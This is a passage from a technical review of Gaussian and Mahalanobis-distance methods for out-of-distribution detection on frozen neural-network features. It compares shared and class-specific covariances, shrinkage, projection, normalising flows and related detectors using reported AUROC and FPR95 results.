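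In this experiment, Maciejewski and colleagues use the square roots of the distances used so far. With the true covariance, a typical point would be 44.7 from the class centre. For test points, the inflation formula predicts 57.7 with 5,000 training points and 47.1 with 20,000. They concluded that a detector could recognise OOD inputs only beyond 62 from the centre with 5,000 training points and beyond 50 with 20,000. The familiar test points end at about those distances, so an input does not have to be 62 away from them to be detectable.

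The minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, widened the gap between training and test points, even with more than five training points per feature.

The next simulation moved the centre of the OOD points by 8 units. Separation, measured by Welch's t statistic (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error), rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000. But the number of test points also rose, which itself increases the statistic. If the distances are roughly Gaussian, the two values correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%.

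Even the true covariance would give only about 76%. A shift of 8 adds 64 to the squared distance, which varies by chance among familiar points with a standard deviation of 63. Most of the difficulty in this simulation therefore came from the number of features, and estimation error accounted for a few percentage points. When Maciejewski and colleagues moved the OOD points by 32 units, estimation error no longer mattered.

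A full covariance matrix was far more useful when the OOD data had a different correlation structure. With 20,000 training points and a shift of 8, the researchers gave 1,000 of the familiar features a correlation of 0.5 and left the OOD features uncorrelated. The statistic rose from 95 to 1,278, which corresponds to an increase in AUROC from about 75% to practically 100%. Familiar points vary very little in directions that break the correlations, so an OOD point stands out there.

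Maciejewski and colleagues then compared four kinds of distance on two real networks. A ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 had 2,048 features, and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100 had 1,664. The AUROC values were:

| Training data | OOD data | Class-specific, full | Shared, full | Class-specific, diagonal | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 98.8% |
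| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.3% | 91.1% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.3% | 81.8% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 73.3% |

For the CIFAR-10 network, the inflation formula gives a factor of 1.69 for class-specific covariances. Consistent with this, the gap between training and test distances was much larger with class-specific covariances (average t statistic 40.1) than with a shared covariance (8.8). Euclidean distance, which requires no covariance, had a statistic of 8.9, so the gap that remained with a shared covariance probably came from the network's closer fit to its training images.

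Yet the class-specific covariances beat the shared one by 7.7 points with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and lost by only 1.8 with house numbers. So noisy class-specific estimates can still detect OOD inputs better than a stable shared one, at least for this network. The results with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data are harder to interpret because, with 500 images per class and 1,664 features, the class covariances have no inverse, and Maciejewski and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with that. Euclidean distance beat both full covariances in three of the four tests on photographs, so neither was clearly worth estimating on these networks.

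### Classes with very few images

The shortage is worst in long-tailed training sets, where most classes are rare. The comparison by Peng and colleagues described earlier covered normalised features from 11 networks for long-tailed CIFAR-10. They also tested the original features, and a second group of 11 networks for long-tailed CIFAR-100. One network in each group was a plain classifier with a correction for class frequency. The others came from specialised training methods, and four in each group had also trained on auxiliary OOD images. These are the AUROC values for the plain classifiers and the averages over all 11 networks:

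| Training data | Networks | Original, class-specific | Original, shared | Normalised, class-specific | Normalised, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Plain | 46.5% | 45.4% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | All 11 | 57.8% | 60.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | Plain | 50.4% | 54.8% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | All 11 | 55.1% | 50.5% | 69.1% | 73.4% |

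Normalisation mattered much more than sharing a covariance across classes. For the plain CIFAR-10 classifier, sharing slightly lowered AUROC on the original features but raised it by 8 points on the normalised ones. Across both datasets, sharing lowered AUROC in 12 of 22 cases on the original features and in 4 of 22 on the normalised ones. Having too few images per class cannot be the only problem, because sharing eases that shortage for both kinds of features.

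Peng and colleagues found that rare classes had longer feature vectors than common ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.49 in the networks they plotted. A shared covariance gives more weight to the common classes, so on the original features it probably understates the spread of the rare ones. A class-specific covariance can at least adapt to the longer vectors. Normalisation removes the difference in length, which reduces the disadvantage of sharing a covariance.

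Sharing the covariance hurt in four cases on normalised features, three of them with networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two of those three networks were trained with EAT, which adds outputs for abstaining. Their AUROC fell from 74.1% to 70.2% with auxiliary OOD images and from 68.2% to 65.6% without them. The third was trained with COCL, which learns a separate class for outliers, and its AUROC fell from 72.9% to 70.6%. The only loss on CIFAR-100 was for a network trained with AdaptOD, which adapts its model of outliers at test time. Its AUROC fell from 57.2% to 51.4%, but it classified only 33% of familiar images correctly, so its features may have been poor whichever covariance was used.

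Peng and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the covariance matrices for four CIFAR-100 networks, which is roughly the number of directions with appreciable variance. The median was 3.3 for class-specific covariances on original features and 115.5 for the shared covariance on normalised features. This agrees with the rank argument, but the two cases differ in their features as well as in the type of covariance.

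The same limitation applies to their test on ImageNet-100-LT, a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, with other ImageNet classes as near-OOD data. Switching from class-specific covariances on original features to a shared one on normalised features raised AUROC for all eight networks, from an average of 46.1% to 78.4%. The plain classifier improved least, from 52.9% to 63.5%. Without results for the two intermediate combinations, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from sharing, though the CIFAR results suggest that most came from normalisation.

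### Adding a constant to every variance

The simplest way to make a matrix invertible is to add a ridge term, a small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal:

$$\Sigma_c+\lambda I .$$

Adding $\lambda$ to every variance keeps them all above zero and takes negligible extra computation. But in directions where the class's training images do not vary, $\lambda$ alone determines how much a deviation adds to the distance, and the right value cannot be determined from those images. A CIFAR-100 class has 13 such directions. If a new image of that class deviates by 0.01 along each, they add 1,300 to the distance with $\lambda=10^{-6}$, the default in the pytorch-ood library, 13 with $\lambda=10^{-4}$, and 0.13 with $\lambda=10^{-2}$.

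When shrinking towards a multiple of the identity, we can instead estimate the constant from the data, as in the Ledoit–Wolf method described earlier. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) describes the choice as a trade-off between the identity matrix, which is stable but biased, and the sample covariance, which is unbiased but noisy. This kind of shrinkage works well if the true variances are similar in all directions. If they differ greatly, a single constant can be too small for high-variance directions and too large for low-variance ones.

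### Fewer entries or fewer directions

Diagonal covariances and projection to fewer directions both reduce the number of entries and the computing cost. For 1,000 classes and 768 features, the approximate requirements, leaving aside the class means, are:

| Covariance | Entries to estimate | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, full | 295,000 | 1.4 million |
| Class-specific, diagonal | 768,000 | 1.5 million |
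| Class-specific, full, after projection to 128 directions | 8.3 million | 17 million |
| Class-specific, full | 295 million | 590 million |

The shared matrix requires less computation because a program can transform the features once and then measure Euclidean distances to all the class means. With class-specific matrices, it has to repeat the transformation for every class. At four bytes per entry, the full class-specific matrices take about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 1.2 megabytes for the shared one.

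A diagonal covariance matrix has an inverse whenever every feature varies within the class, even if the class has only a few images. But it discards the correlations between features that made OOD points easy to detect in the simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues. In their tests on real networks, the diagonal version was the best of the four distances at detecting house numbers with the CIFAR-100 network but the worst with the CIFAR-10 network.

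Projection to 128 directions would lower the inflation factor for an ImageNet class from 2.45 to 1.11. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, fitted class-specific Gaussians in 128 directions to the features of CLIP and a similar network, to detect misclassified images rather than OOD inputs. Projection raised the AUROC of the Gaussian score from 82.5% to 87.7% on ImageNet and from 84.8% to 93.2% on photographs of food. It lowered the AUROC slightly on flowers and by 1.7 points on textures.

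Lin and colleagues also varied the number of ImageNet images per class. After projection, diagonal covariances worked better with fewer than about 400 images per class, and full covariances worked better with more. At 400 images, there are about three images for each remaining direction, and the inflation factor is 1.48. At the same ratio, an ImageNet class with 1,300 images could support a full covariance in about 400 directions, though the crossover may differ for OOD detection.

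With enough features, even a single covariance for all the data becomes unusable. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied networks that outline the liver in medical scans. For one network, trained on 337 scans, the inverse covariance of the features took 2.6 hours to compute and 75.5 gigabytes to store. The average Mahalanobis distance was 1,203 for the training scans but about 1.5 billion for new ones, whether or not the network handled them well. When used to detect the scans the network handled poorly, the distance had an AUROC of 48%.

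Projection to 256 directions raised this to 93% and cut the time to compute the test distances from 9,354 seconds to 2.8. But the test had only 27 scans, and Woodland and colleagues reported the number of directions that worked best on those scans. For a network that used CT scans, projection raised AUROC only from 41% to 56%, so reducing the dimensions does not always make the distance useful.

*ReMaD* chooses how many directions to keep without using OOD data. It usually keeps enough to cover 99% of the variance, but keeps only enough to cover 95% if the smallest variance among those directions is still more than 1% of the largest. Across 24 combinations of network, training data and near or far OOD data, AUROC was higher than with the full shared covariance in 22, equal in one and lower in one. The largest gain was on far-OOD data for ImageNet, where AUROC rose from 82.8% to 90.6% with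 the MetaCLIP2 network. The means and the reduced matrix took up 2 to 6 megabytes per dataset.

Any such rule may discard the directions that contain the evidence, as happened with house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. A projection chosen from familiar data can make the covariance easier to estimate, but that data alone cannot show the directions in which an unfamiliar input will differ.

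## Does a better fit to familiar data give better detection?

A closer fit to familiar data does not guarantee better detection, which also depends on where unfamiliar inputs fall. If every class had enough images for a precise estimate of its own covariance, class-specific Gaussians would fit familiar data more closely than Gaussians with a shared covariance, and those who favour them expect them to detect more OOD inputs as a result. But in the two-class example from the opening section, the detector with the correct covariances accepts the point (6, 4), while the one with the shared covariance rejects it. If unfamiliar inputs gathered near that point, the shared-covariance detector would catch more of them despite its worse fit.

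If the density of OOD inputs were known, the best possible detector would rank inputs by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(z)}{p_{\text{out}}(z)} .$$

Ranking inputs by the familiar density $p_{\text{in}}$ alone gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ only if $p_{\text{out}}$, the density of out-of-distribution inputs, is constant. A more accurate $p_{\text{in}}$ is sure to help detection only in that case.

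### A density model that fits better and detects worse

The most direct evidence comes from normalising flows, which are networks that transform data into a standard Gaussian through invertible steps and so can compute an exact density for any input. Flows are far more flexible than Gaussians, but they can fail badly on raw images. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), a flow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to celebrity portraits and house numbers than to ImageNet images. Detection improved when the flow modelled high-level features instead of pixels.

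In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted flows to frozen features scaled to unit length. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD data, AUROC was 96.1% after the flow had trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and 84.4% after 1,000. As the flow learned the familiar data, the likelihoods of the house numbers rose too and overlapped more with those of the familiar data.

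Overfitting explains part of that fall, because the likelihoods of training and test images also diverged. But AUROC peaked long before the loss on held-out familiar images began to rise, so for part of training the flow got better at describing those images while getting worse at detecting house numbers. The best stopping point depended on the OOD dataset, so it could not be chosen using familiar data alone.

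The results after one epoch also varied widely between OOD datasets. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the flow reached 98.2% on Textures, compared with 90.4% for ReAct, a detector that caps the largest feature values before computing the energy score. On Places, the flow reached 72.5%, the lowest of the five detectors, while ReAct reached 91.9%.

A Gaussian is less flexible than a flow, so these effects may differ in size when the choice is between shared and class-specific covariances. But they show that, on frozen features, either held-out likelihood or detection can improve while the other gets worse.

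### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the general form of the objection. They assume a perfect density model with unlimited data, which removes every problem of estimation. If one then describes the same inputs in different coordinates, without losing information, whether an input counts as an anomaly should not change. But its density does change. For an invertible map $f$,

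$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1},$$

so density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost complete. For any continuous function that stays above some positive minimum, there is an invertible map after which the density at each point equals that function. The map only needs to stretch a single coordinate. It can therefore give familiar inputs low density and anomalies high density. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can even swap the densities of a familiar input and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. So features that follow a perfect Gaussian would not guarantee detection either.

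With a frozen network the coordinates are already fixed, which removes the freedom to choose a misleading map. It does not supply a reason to trust the coordinates, because training selected them for classification. Linear changes are harmless. Replacing $z$ by $Az$ divides every density by the same number, $|\det A|$, and leaves the Mahalanobis distances unchanged once the Gaussians are refitted. Nonlinear changes matter, including ones that researchers use in practice. The radial scaling that Janiak and colleagues propose, $z/\|z\|^\beta$, is invertible unless $\beta=1$, and it turns the true density $p(z)$ into

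$$\frac{\|z\|^{\beta d}}{|1-\beta|}\;p(z).$$

With 768 features and $\beta=0.5$, a vector twice as long as another gains a factor of $2^{384}$ in relative density, or more than $10^{115}$. The scaled vectors contain the same information as the originals, but a density detector could rank them in a very different order. The argument therefore applies to fixed features. It rules out a guarantee that a better fit improves detection, but it doesn't imply that detection will fail on any particular network.

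The argument is also weaker when unfamiliar inputs land where familiar ones almost never do. If the familiar density is zero at some point, it stays zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, since even slight noise in the data would make it so, and they doubt that familiar and anomalous data are ever fully separate. But a clear gap can be enough in practice. In the ResNet that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on digits, the densities of digits and clothing did not overlap. The argument matters more for near-OOD detection, where the two groups share much of the feature space.

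Le Lan and Dinh's preferred remedy is a ratio of two densities, because the determinant appears in both and cancels. This requires an explicit assumption about how anomalies are distributed. The relative Mahalanobis distance is one such ratio, and it assumes that anomalies follow a single wide Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Using $p_{\text{in}}$ alone implicitly assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the feature space.

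### How a covariance weights each direction

The Mahalanobis distance shows where such a guess enters a Gaussian detector. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the covariance and $\lambda_i$ its variances along them. Then

$$D_c(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad y_i=u_i^\top(z-\mu_c).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance gives the largest weights to the directions of lowest variance. If the covariance is right, each direction contributes 1 to it on average for a member of the class. An OOD input stands out only in directions where its contribution is larger.

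For familiar data, a mistake in $\lambda_i$ costs the same wherever it occurs. Using a variance $k$ times the true one lowers the average log-likelihood by $\tfrac12(1/k-1+\log k)$ in any direction. For detection, the location of the mistake is crucial. Take a class with 100 uncorrelated features, and OOD inputs whose mean differs from it by four standard deviations along one of them:

| Covariance used | Loss of log-likelihood | Extra distance of OOD inputs | Standard deviation, familiar inputs | Ratio |
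|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 16 | 14.1 | 1.13 |
| Variance 4 times too small, same direction | 0.81 | 64 | 15.2 | 4.22 |
| Variance 4 times too large, same direction | 0.32 | 4 | 14.1 | 0.28 |
| Variance 4 times too small, another direction | 0.81 | 16 | 15.2 | 1.05 |

The covariance tied for the worst fit detects by far the best, because its error happens to magnify the one direction that matters for detection. The same error in another direction slightly harms detection. A shared covariance is too small for wide classes and too large for compact ones, so replacing it with the correct covariance for each class can help or hurt.

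### Why low-variance directions reveal outliers

In the experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi described earlier, the nine directions of greatest variance in a CIFAR-10 network held about 70% of the variance and supported classification, but detecting house numbers depended almost entirely on the other 503. Familiar images varied little along those 503 directions. House numbers varied more, and dividing by a small $\lambda_i$ magnified the difference. The difference probably arose because the classifier learned to give its training images consistent values along these directions, while nothing in its training constrained other images.

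If the Mahalanobis distance uses information that the classifier does not, it should complement a detector based on the softmax. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN, which rescales the softmax, to their label-free Mahalanobis distance. They used several layers and input perturbation, tuned on images of house numbers, and tested on LSUN scenes. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 81.1% for ODIN, 88.1% for the distance and 96.9% for the combination. For one trained on CIFAR-100, however, the combination reached only 56.4%, compared with 76.7% for the distance alone.

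A richer covariance clearly helped in one case, detecting defects in manufactured products. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* fits one Gaussian to frozen features of flawless items. At the best layer of an EfficientNet-B4, the full covariance had an AUROC of 96.7%, against 85.1% for a diagonal one and 82.9% for Euclidean distance. Again, the low-variance directions separated flawless items from defective ones. Yet with a threshold from the chi-square distribution, keeping only the high-variance directions reduced false alarms but worsened detection. Apparently, the directions that revealed the defects were also those where the Gaussian fit new flawless items least well.

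### Separation direction by direction

Janiak and colleagues examined whether this pattern holds across modern ImageNet networks, always with a shared covariance. For each direction they measured the separation

$$S_i=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[y_i^2]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[y_i^2]\Big),$$

where ID stands for in-distribution and $y_i$ is the deviation from the nearest class mean. They then recomputed FPR95 with only the leading directions, which have the most variance, or only the trailing ones.

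Some networks needed only a few leading directions to come close to their best FPR95, and others needed most of the directions. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best mainly with trailing directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet had. Larger separation did not reliably mean better detection. One version of BEiTv2, another transformer, had stronger separation than a second version along many directions but detected no better. $S_i$ compares averages, but detection also gets worse when familiar images vary a lot around their average.

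Janiak and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the familiar features that would predict detection, and arrived at a product of two numbers. One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, roughly the number of directions in which a vector's neighbours spread out. They estimate it from the distances $r_j$ to the 50 nearest neighbours and average over the dataset:

$$m(z)=-\left[\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\log\frac{r_j(z)}{r_{50}(z)}\right]^{-1}.$$

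The other is the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, ordered from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variance. Networks with low $m|s|$ tended to have low FPR95, so a network whose features spread locally in many directions could detect well only if its variances decreased slowly. Neither number measures how well a Gaussian describes the features.

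### Choosing the radial scaling

Janiak and colleagues use the same product, $m|s|$, to choose $\beta$. A program tries values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2, refits the shared covariance and computes $m|s|$ for each, then picks the most pronounced turning point inside that range. This requires no OOD data, but the justification is weak. For most networks the turning point is a maximum, even though low values of $m|s|$ predict good detection in comparisons between networks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a relation between networks need not hold within one. They argue instead that such quantities track how much the scores of familiar images vary. A formula using three of these quantities, fitted separately to each network, tracked that variation only moderately, with a median rank correlation of 0.54.

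The results on 21 networks, averaged over five OOD datasets, include these FPR95 values:

| Network | No scaling | Full normalisation | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02, pretrained only | 53.4% | 44.6% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B, CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K and 1K | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B, augreg, 21k | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-S, augreg, 21k | 51.0% | 41.6% | 42.6% |
| EVA02-L | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
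| Average of all 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

The chosen exponent beat both alternatives on ten networks, tied with the better alternative on four and lost to it on seven. Its average advantage over full normalisation is only 0.4 points, so the method is useful mainly because it avoids most of the damage on networks where normalisation hurts, such as the augreg ViT-B. Scaling mattered even less with the relative distance, where the averages were 38.3%, 37.5% and 37.3%.

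The best possible exponents are more informative than the chosen ones about whether a better fit improves detection. Janiak and colleagues note that moderate positive exponents often bring the features closer to Gaussians with equal covariances, but the best exponent for detection was sometimes negative.

### Giving the two kinds of direction separate weights

Since some OOD inputs deviate in directions that separate the classes and others in the rest, a detector can score the two parts separately. Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *WDiscOOD*, first rescale the features so that the shared within-class covariance has variance 1 in every direction. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the directions in which the class means differ most. Writing $g(z)$ for the part of the vector in those directions and $h(z)$ for the remainder, their score is

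$$\min_c\|g(z)-g(\mu_c)\|+\alpha\,\|h(z)-h(\mu_0)\|,$$

with the sign chosen so that high values mean unfamiliar. The first term is the distance to the nearest class mean, and the second is the distance to the mean of all the training data. They used 1,000 class-separating directions and $\alpha=5$ for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, and 500 directions and $\alpha=1$ for a vision transformer with 768.

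Averaged over six OOD datasets for ImageNet, FPR95 was:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, shared covariance | 53.20% | 27.22% |
| Remainder alone | 53.74% | 30.35% |
| Both parts, weighted | 49.85% | 26.38% |

On the ResNet-50, the remainder alone detected OOD inputs almost as well as the full Mahalanobis distance, although it contains practically no class information. The class-separating part did better on iNaturalist and the scene datasets SUN and Places, while the remainder did better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. The best weighting of the two parts therefore depends on the OOD data and cannot be determined from familiar data.

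Chen and colleagues improved detection without improving the fit. Both detectors use the same shared covariance, and the new score mainly changes the weight of each part. The gain was 3.4 points on the ResNet-50 and less than one point on the transformer. On the ResNet-50, the combined score beat either part alone over a wide range of $\alpha$.

### When training removes the useful directions

None of this helps if unfamiliar inputs no longer differ from familiar ones in the remaining directions. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Features that would distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene are the same for every class, so they do not help the network classify. Training tends to suppress them, which is a form of feature collapse.

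In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank of the features was close to the number of classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but their effective rank was 5.2 on slides of colon tissue with six training classes. The two exceptions, photographs of rocks and of waste, have images that vary widely within each class.

Yang and colleagues argue that changing the distance measure cannot fix this. If both familiar and OOD vectors have an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ outside the class-separating directions, and the detector adds a ridge term $\lambda$ to every variance, the directions outside contribute on the order of $\tau^2/\lambda$ to the distance, which is negligible when $\tau^2$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. The conclusion depends on the ridge, though, because a smaller $\lambda$ would magnify any remaining difference between familiar and OOD vectors. There was such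 a difference on the six collapsed datasets, where OOD images had longer components outside the main directions than familiar ones in 28 of 30 train-test splits.

Their remedy changes the training. A frozen DINOv2 network, which learned from varied images without labels, acts as a teacher. The program removes the directions that separate the class means from the teacher's features, and the student network must predict what is left while it learns to classify. After training, the student works alone. These are the results for the Mahalanobis distance, where FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD ones:

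| Network | Other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-50, with teacher | 13.94% | 59.07% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the classes | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.09% | 81.21% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 raised its error on other domains from about 1% to 22% but lowered its error on held-out classes by 13 points. Classification training suppresses the feature directions needed to recognise another domain and strengthens those needed to recognise a new class within the same domain. Fitting the Gaussians more closely to the fine-tuned features cannot restore information that those features no longer contain.

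### What would settle the question

A class's own covariance improves detection when unfamiliar inputs deviate in directions where that class varies less than the shared covariance implies, and there are enough images to estimate those small variances. There is some reason to expect this often, because the weight $1/\lambda_i$ grows quickly as the variance $\lambda_i$ shrinks. Averaged over classes, a deviation of fixed size therefore counts for more with class-specific variances than with the shared one. But the nearest-class score uses only the smallest distance, and an unfamiliar input is most likely to come close to a class with large variances, whose own covariance makes the input look more familiar than the shared one does.

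To find out which effect dominates, an experiment would have to vary only the covariance. It would use frozen features from several networks and move the weight on the shared covariance from 0% to 100% in small steps. At each step it would record the average log-likelihood of familiar images not used to train the network or fit the Gaussians, along with the AUROC on several near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. Held-out images are essential because a more flexible model nearly always gives the training images a higher likelihood. The full experiment should be run once with distance as the score and once with mixture density, since the two treat wide classes differently. Likelihoods are comparable only between models of the same features, because rescaling the features changes every density.

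Linderman and colleagues came closest to testing this, comparing several covariance models on the same features with closely related scores. But their algorithm set the amount of sharing from the training features, so they tested each model at only one amount per dataset. Testing a full range would show whether held-out likelihood and AUROC peak at the same amount. If they do on most OOD datasets, users can choose the covariance from familiar data alone. If the AUROC peak instead moves from one OOD dataset to another, users have to make an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

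## Does the covariance choice matter more than the network, the data and the kind of shift?

The results so far suggest that the choice of covariance is seldom the largest influence on detection. When Linderman and colleagues replaced the shared covariance in their mixture with full class-specific ones, near-OOD AUROC changed by about one point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 8.6 points on ImageNet. Moving from near to far OOD data with the shared covariance changed AUROC by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 2.8 on CIFAR-100 and 13.4 on ImageNet. The network can matter even more, as the FPR95 of the plain shared-covariance score varied by more than 75 points across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks.

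These comparisons are rough, because the effect of a factor depends on how much one varies it. Users can always choose the covariance, but they often can't choose the network and can't choose which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### New classes, changed conditions and unrelated inputs

An out-of-distribution input may belong to a new class, such as a tumour type missing from the training data. Researchers call this a semantic shift. The input may instead belong to a familiar class but come from changed conditions, such as another camera, another hospital or heavy noise. Researchers call this a covariate shift, a term unrelated to covariance matrices. Or the input may have nothing to do with the task, like a street photograph given to a network for tissue slides.

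A Gaussian score changes under any of these if the feature vector moves away from the training classes. The score is a single number, so it can't distinguish between them.

Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should react to changed conditions. The DDU experiments on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs counted a reaction as a success, whereas *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* counts a noisy photograph of a familiar class as in-distribution, so flagging it is an error. The right choice depends on whether the classifier stays accurate under the new conditions. If a hospital's new scanner changes the images but the diagnoses stay accurate, flagging every scan makes the detector useless, but the same flags are correct if the diagnoses get worse.

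*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) measured how well the distance predicts such failures by computing the rank correlation between each input's Mahalanobis distance and the network's loss on it, using both familiar and shifted data. The correlation was 0.40 on CIFAR-10, 0.32 on CIFAR-100 and 0.39 on ImageNet, where the shifted images had severe artificial corruption. It was 0.49 for a network that predicts a number from photographs of faces, but only 0.08 for one that predicts a ship's engine power. It was positive in every run, so the distance carries information about errors, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular prediction will fail.

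Their method, TrustMix, does not flag inputs. It blends the network's prediction $p_f$ with a cautious fallback $p_0$:

$$p(y\mid x)=T(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+\big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_0(y\mid x).$$

The weight $T(x)$ falls towards zero as the distance grows. A small network, trained only on held-out familiar data, sets how fast it falls. For classification, TrustMix applies the same idea to the class scores before the softmax. On corrupted photographs of faces, the median loss fell from 8.36 to 1.57. A simpler method that used the same distance to widen the network's predicted uncertainty gave a median loss of 2.12.

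Ziomek and colleagues also replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the energy score on corrupted ImageNet photographs. With a vision transformer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.1 points with the distance and 2.3 with the energy score. With a ResNet-152, the gaps were 6.9 and 10.3 points. So even replacing the Gaussian with a different kind of score made much difference on only one of the two networks. TrustMix fits one label-free Gaussian at each of several layers and averages the distances. It uses neither a shared within-class covariance nor class-specific ones, so its results cannot show which of those works better.

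### When conditions change for every image

Changed conditions can also hide new classes. Suppose a change in lighting adds the same vector $\delta$ to the features of every image. As long as the nearest class stays the same, the distance becomes

$$D_c(z+\delta)=D_c(z)+2\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)+\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

With a shared covariance, the last term is the same for every image. If it is 1,000 and there are 768 Gaussian features, familiar images have an average distance of 1,768 instead of 768, and a detector with the chi-square threshold of 834 rejects practically all of them. A higher threshold would fix that, but the middle term varies between images and raises the standard deviation of familiar distances from 39 to 74. For OOD inputs that would add 64 to the distance in an unrelated direction, this lowers the AUROC from about 87% to 73%.

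With class-specific covariances, the last term is $\delta^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}\delta$, which is larger for compact classes. For a class with half the shared variance in every direction, it would be 2,000 instead of 1,000, so no single threshold could correct for the change. This is an argument for sharing the covariance when conditions change for all inputs alike, but real changes are less uniform, and the argument has yet to be tested experimentally.

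*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both the familiar and the OOD images. On ImageNet, the AUROC of detectors that rely on training statistics dropped to around 50%. The paper includes Mahalanobis distance, ViM and nearest-neighbour detection in this group. Nearest-neighbour detection fits no covariance, so a different covariance would probably not have prevented the drop.

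*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* addresses this problem by updating the reference points during use. The detector keeps one average feature vector for inputs that seem familiar and another for those that seem OOD. It scores each new input by its relative Euclidean distance to the two averages, then updates them. Its AUROC was at least 9.04 points higher than that of earlier detectors on corrupted ImageNet images and 5.10 points higher on clean ones. Half of every batch in the main tests was OOD, which made the task easier than it would often be in practice. The experiment did not compare shared and class-specific covariances.

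### How detector rankings depend on the network

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first published in November 2025 and since revised, examined how the best detector changes with the network and its training. The researchers studied 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet as training data. They trained the VGG networks with three methods. One added a separate output that estimates confidence, another gave the network the correct label in exchange for a penalty, and the third added an option to abstain.

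The study divided the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. The groups depend on the training data, so house numbers are in the middle group for CIFAR but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. The researchers compared 22 scores by how many errors a system would still accept, averaged over all thresholds.

Their statistical procedure has three steps:

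1. Rank the scores within each combination of training data, training method, OOD dataset and error measure. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
2. If they do, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test at the 5% level.
3. Find the largest sets of scores in which no pair differs significantly. The set that contains the winner is the top group.

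Step 2 does not correct for the large number of comparisons. With a stricter test, the top groups grew but kept all their members. A score's place in a top group is therefore well supported, but exclusion from a top group is weaker evidence that a score is worse.

The best scores depended on both the network and the shift. On VGG networks, scores from the classifier's outputs, such as energy, did best on near-OOD data, while the best scores on middle and far data were mostly geometric, such as the cosine between the feature vector and a class's weight vector. On the transformers, the best scores for middle and far data mainly measured the error in reconstructing a feature vector from a few main directions.

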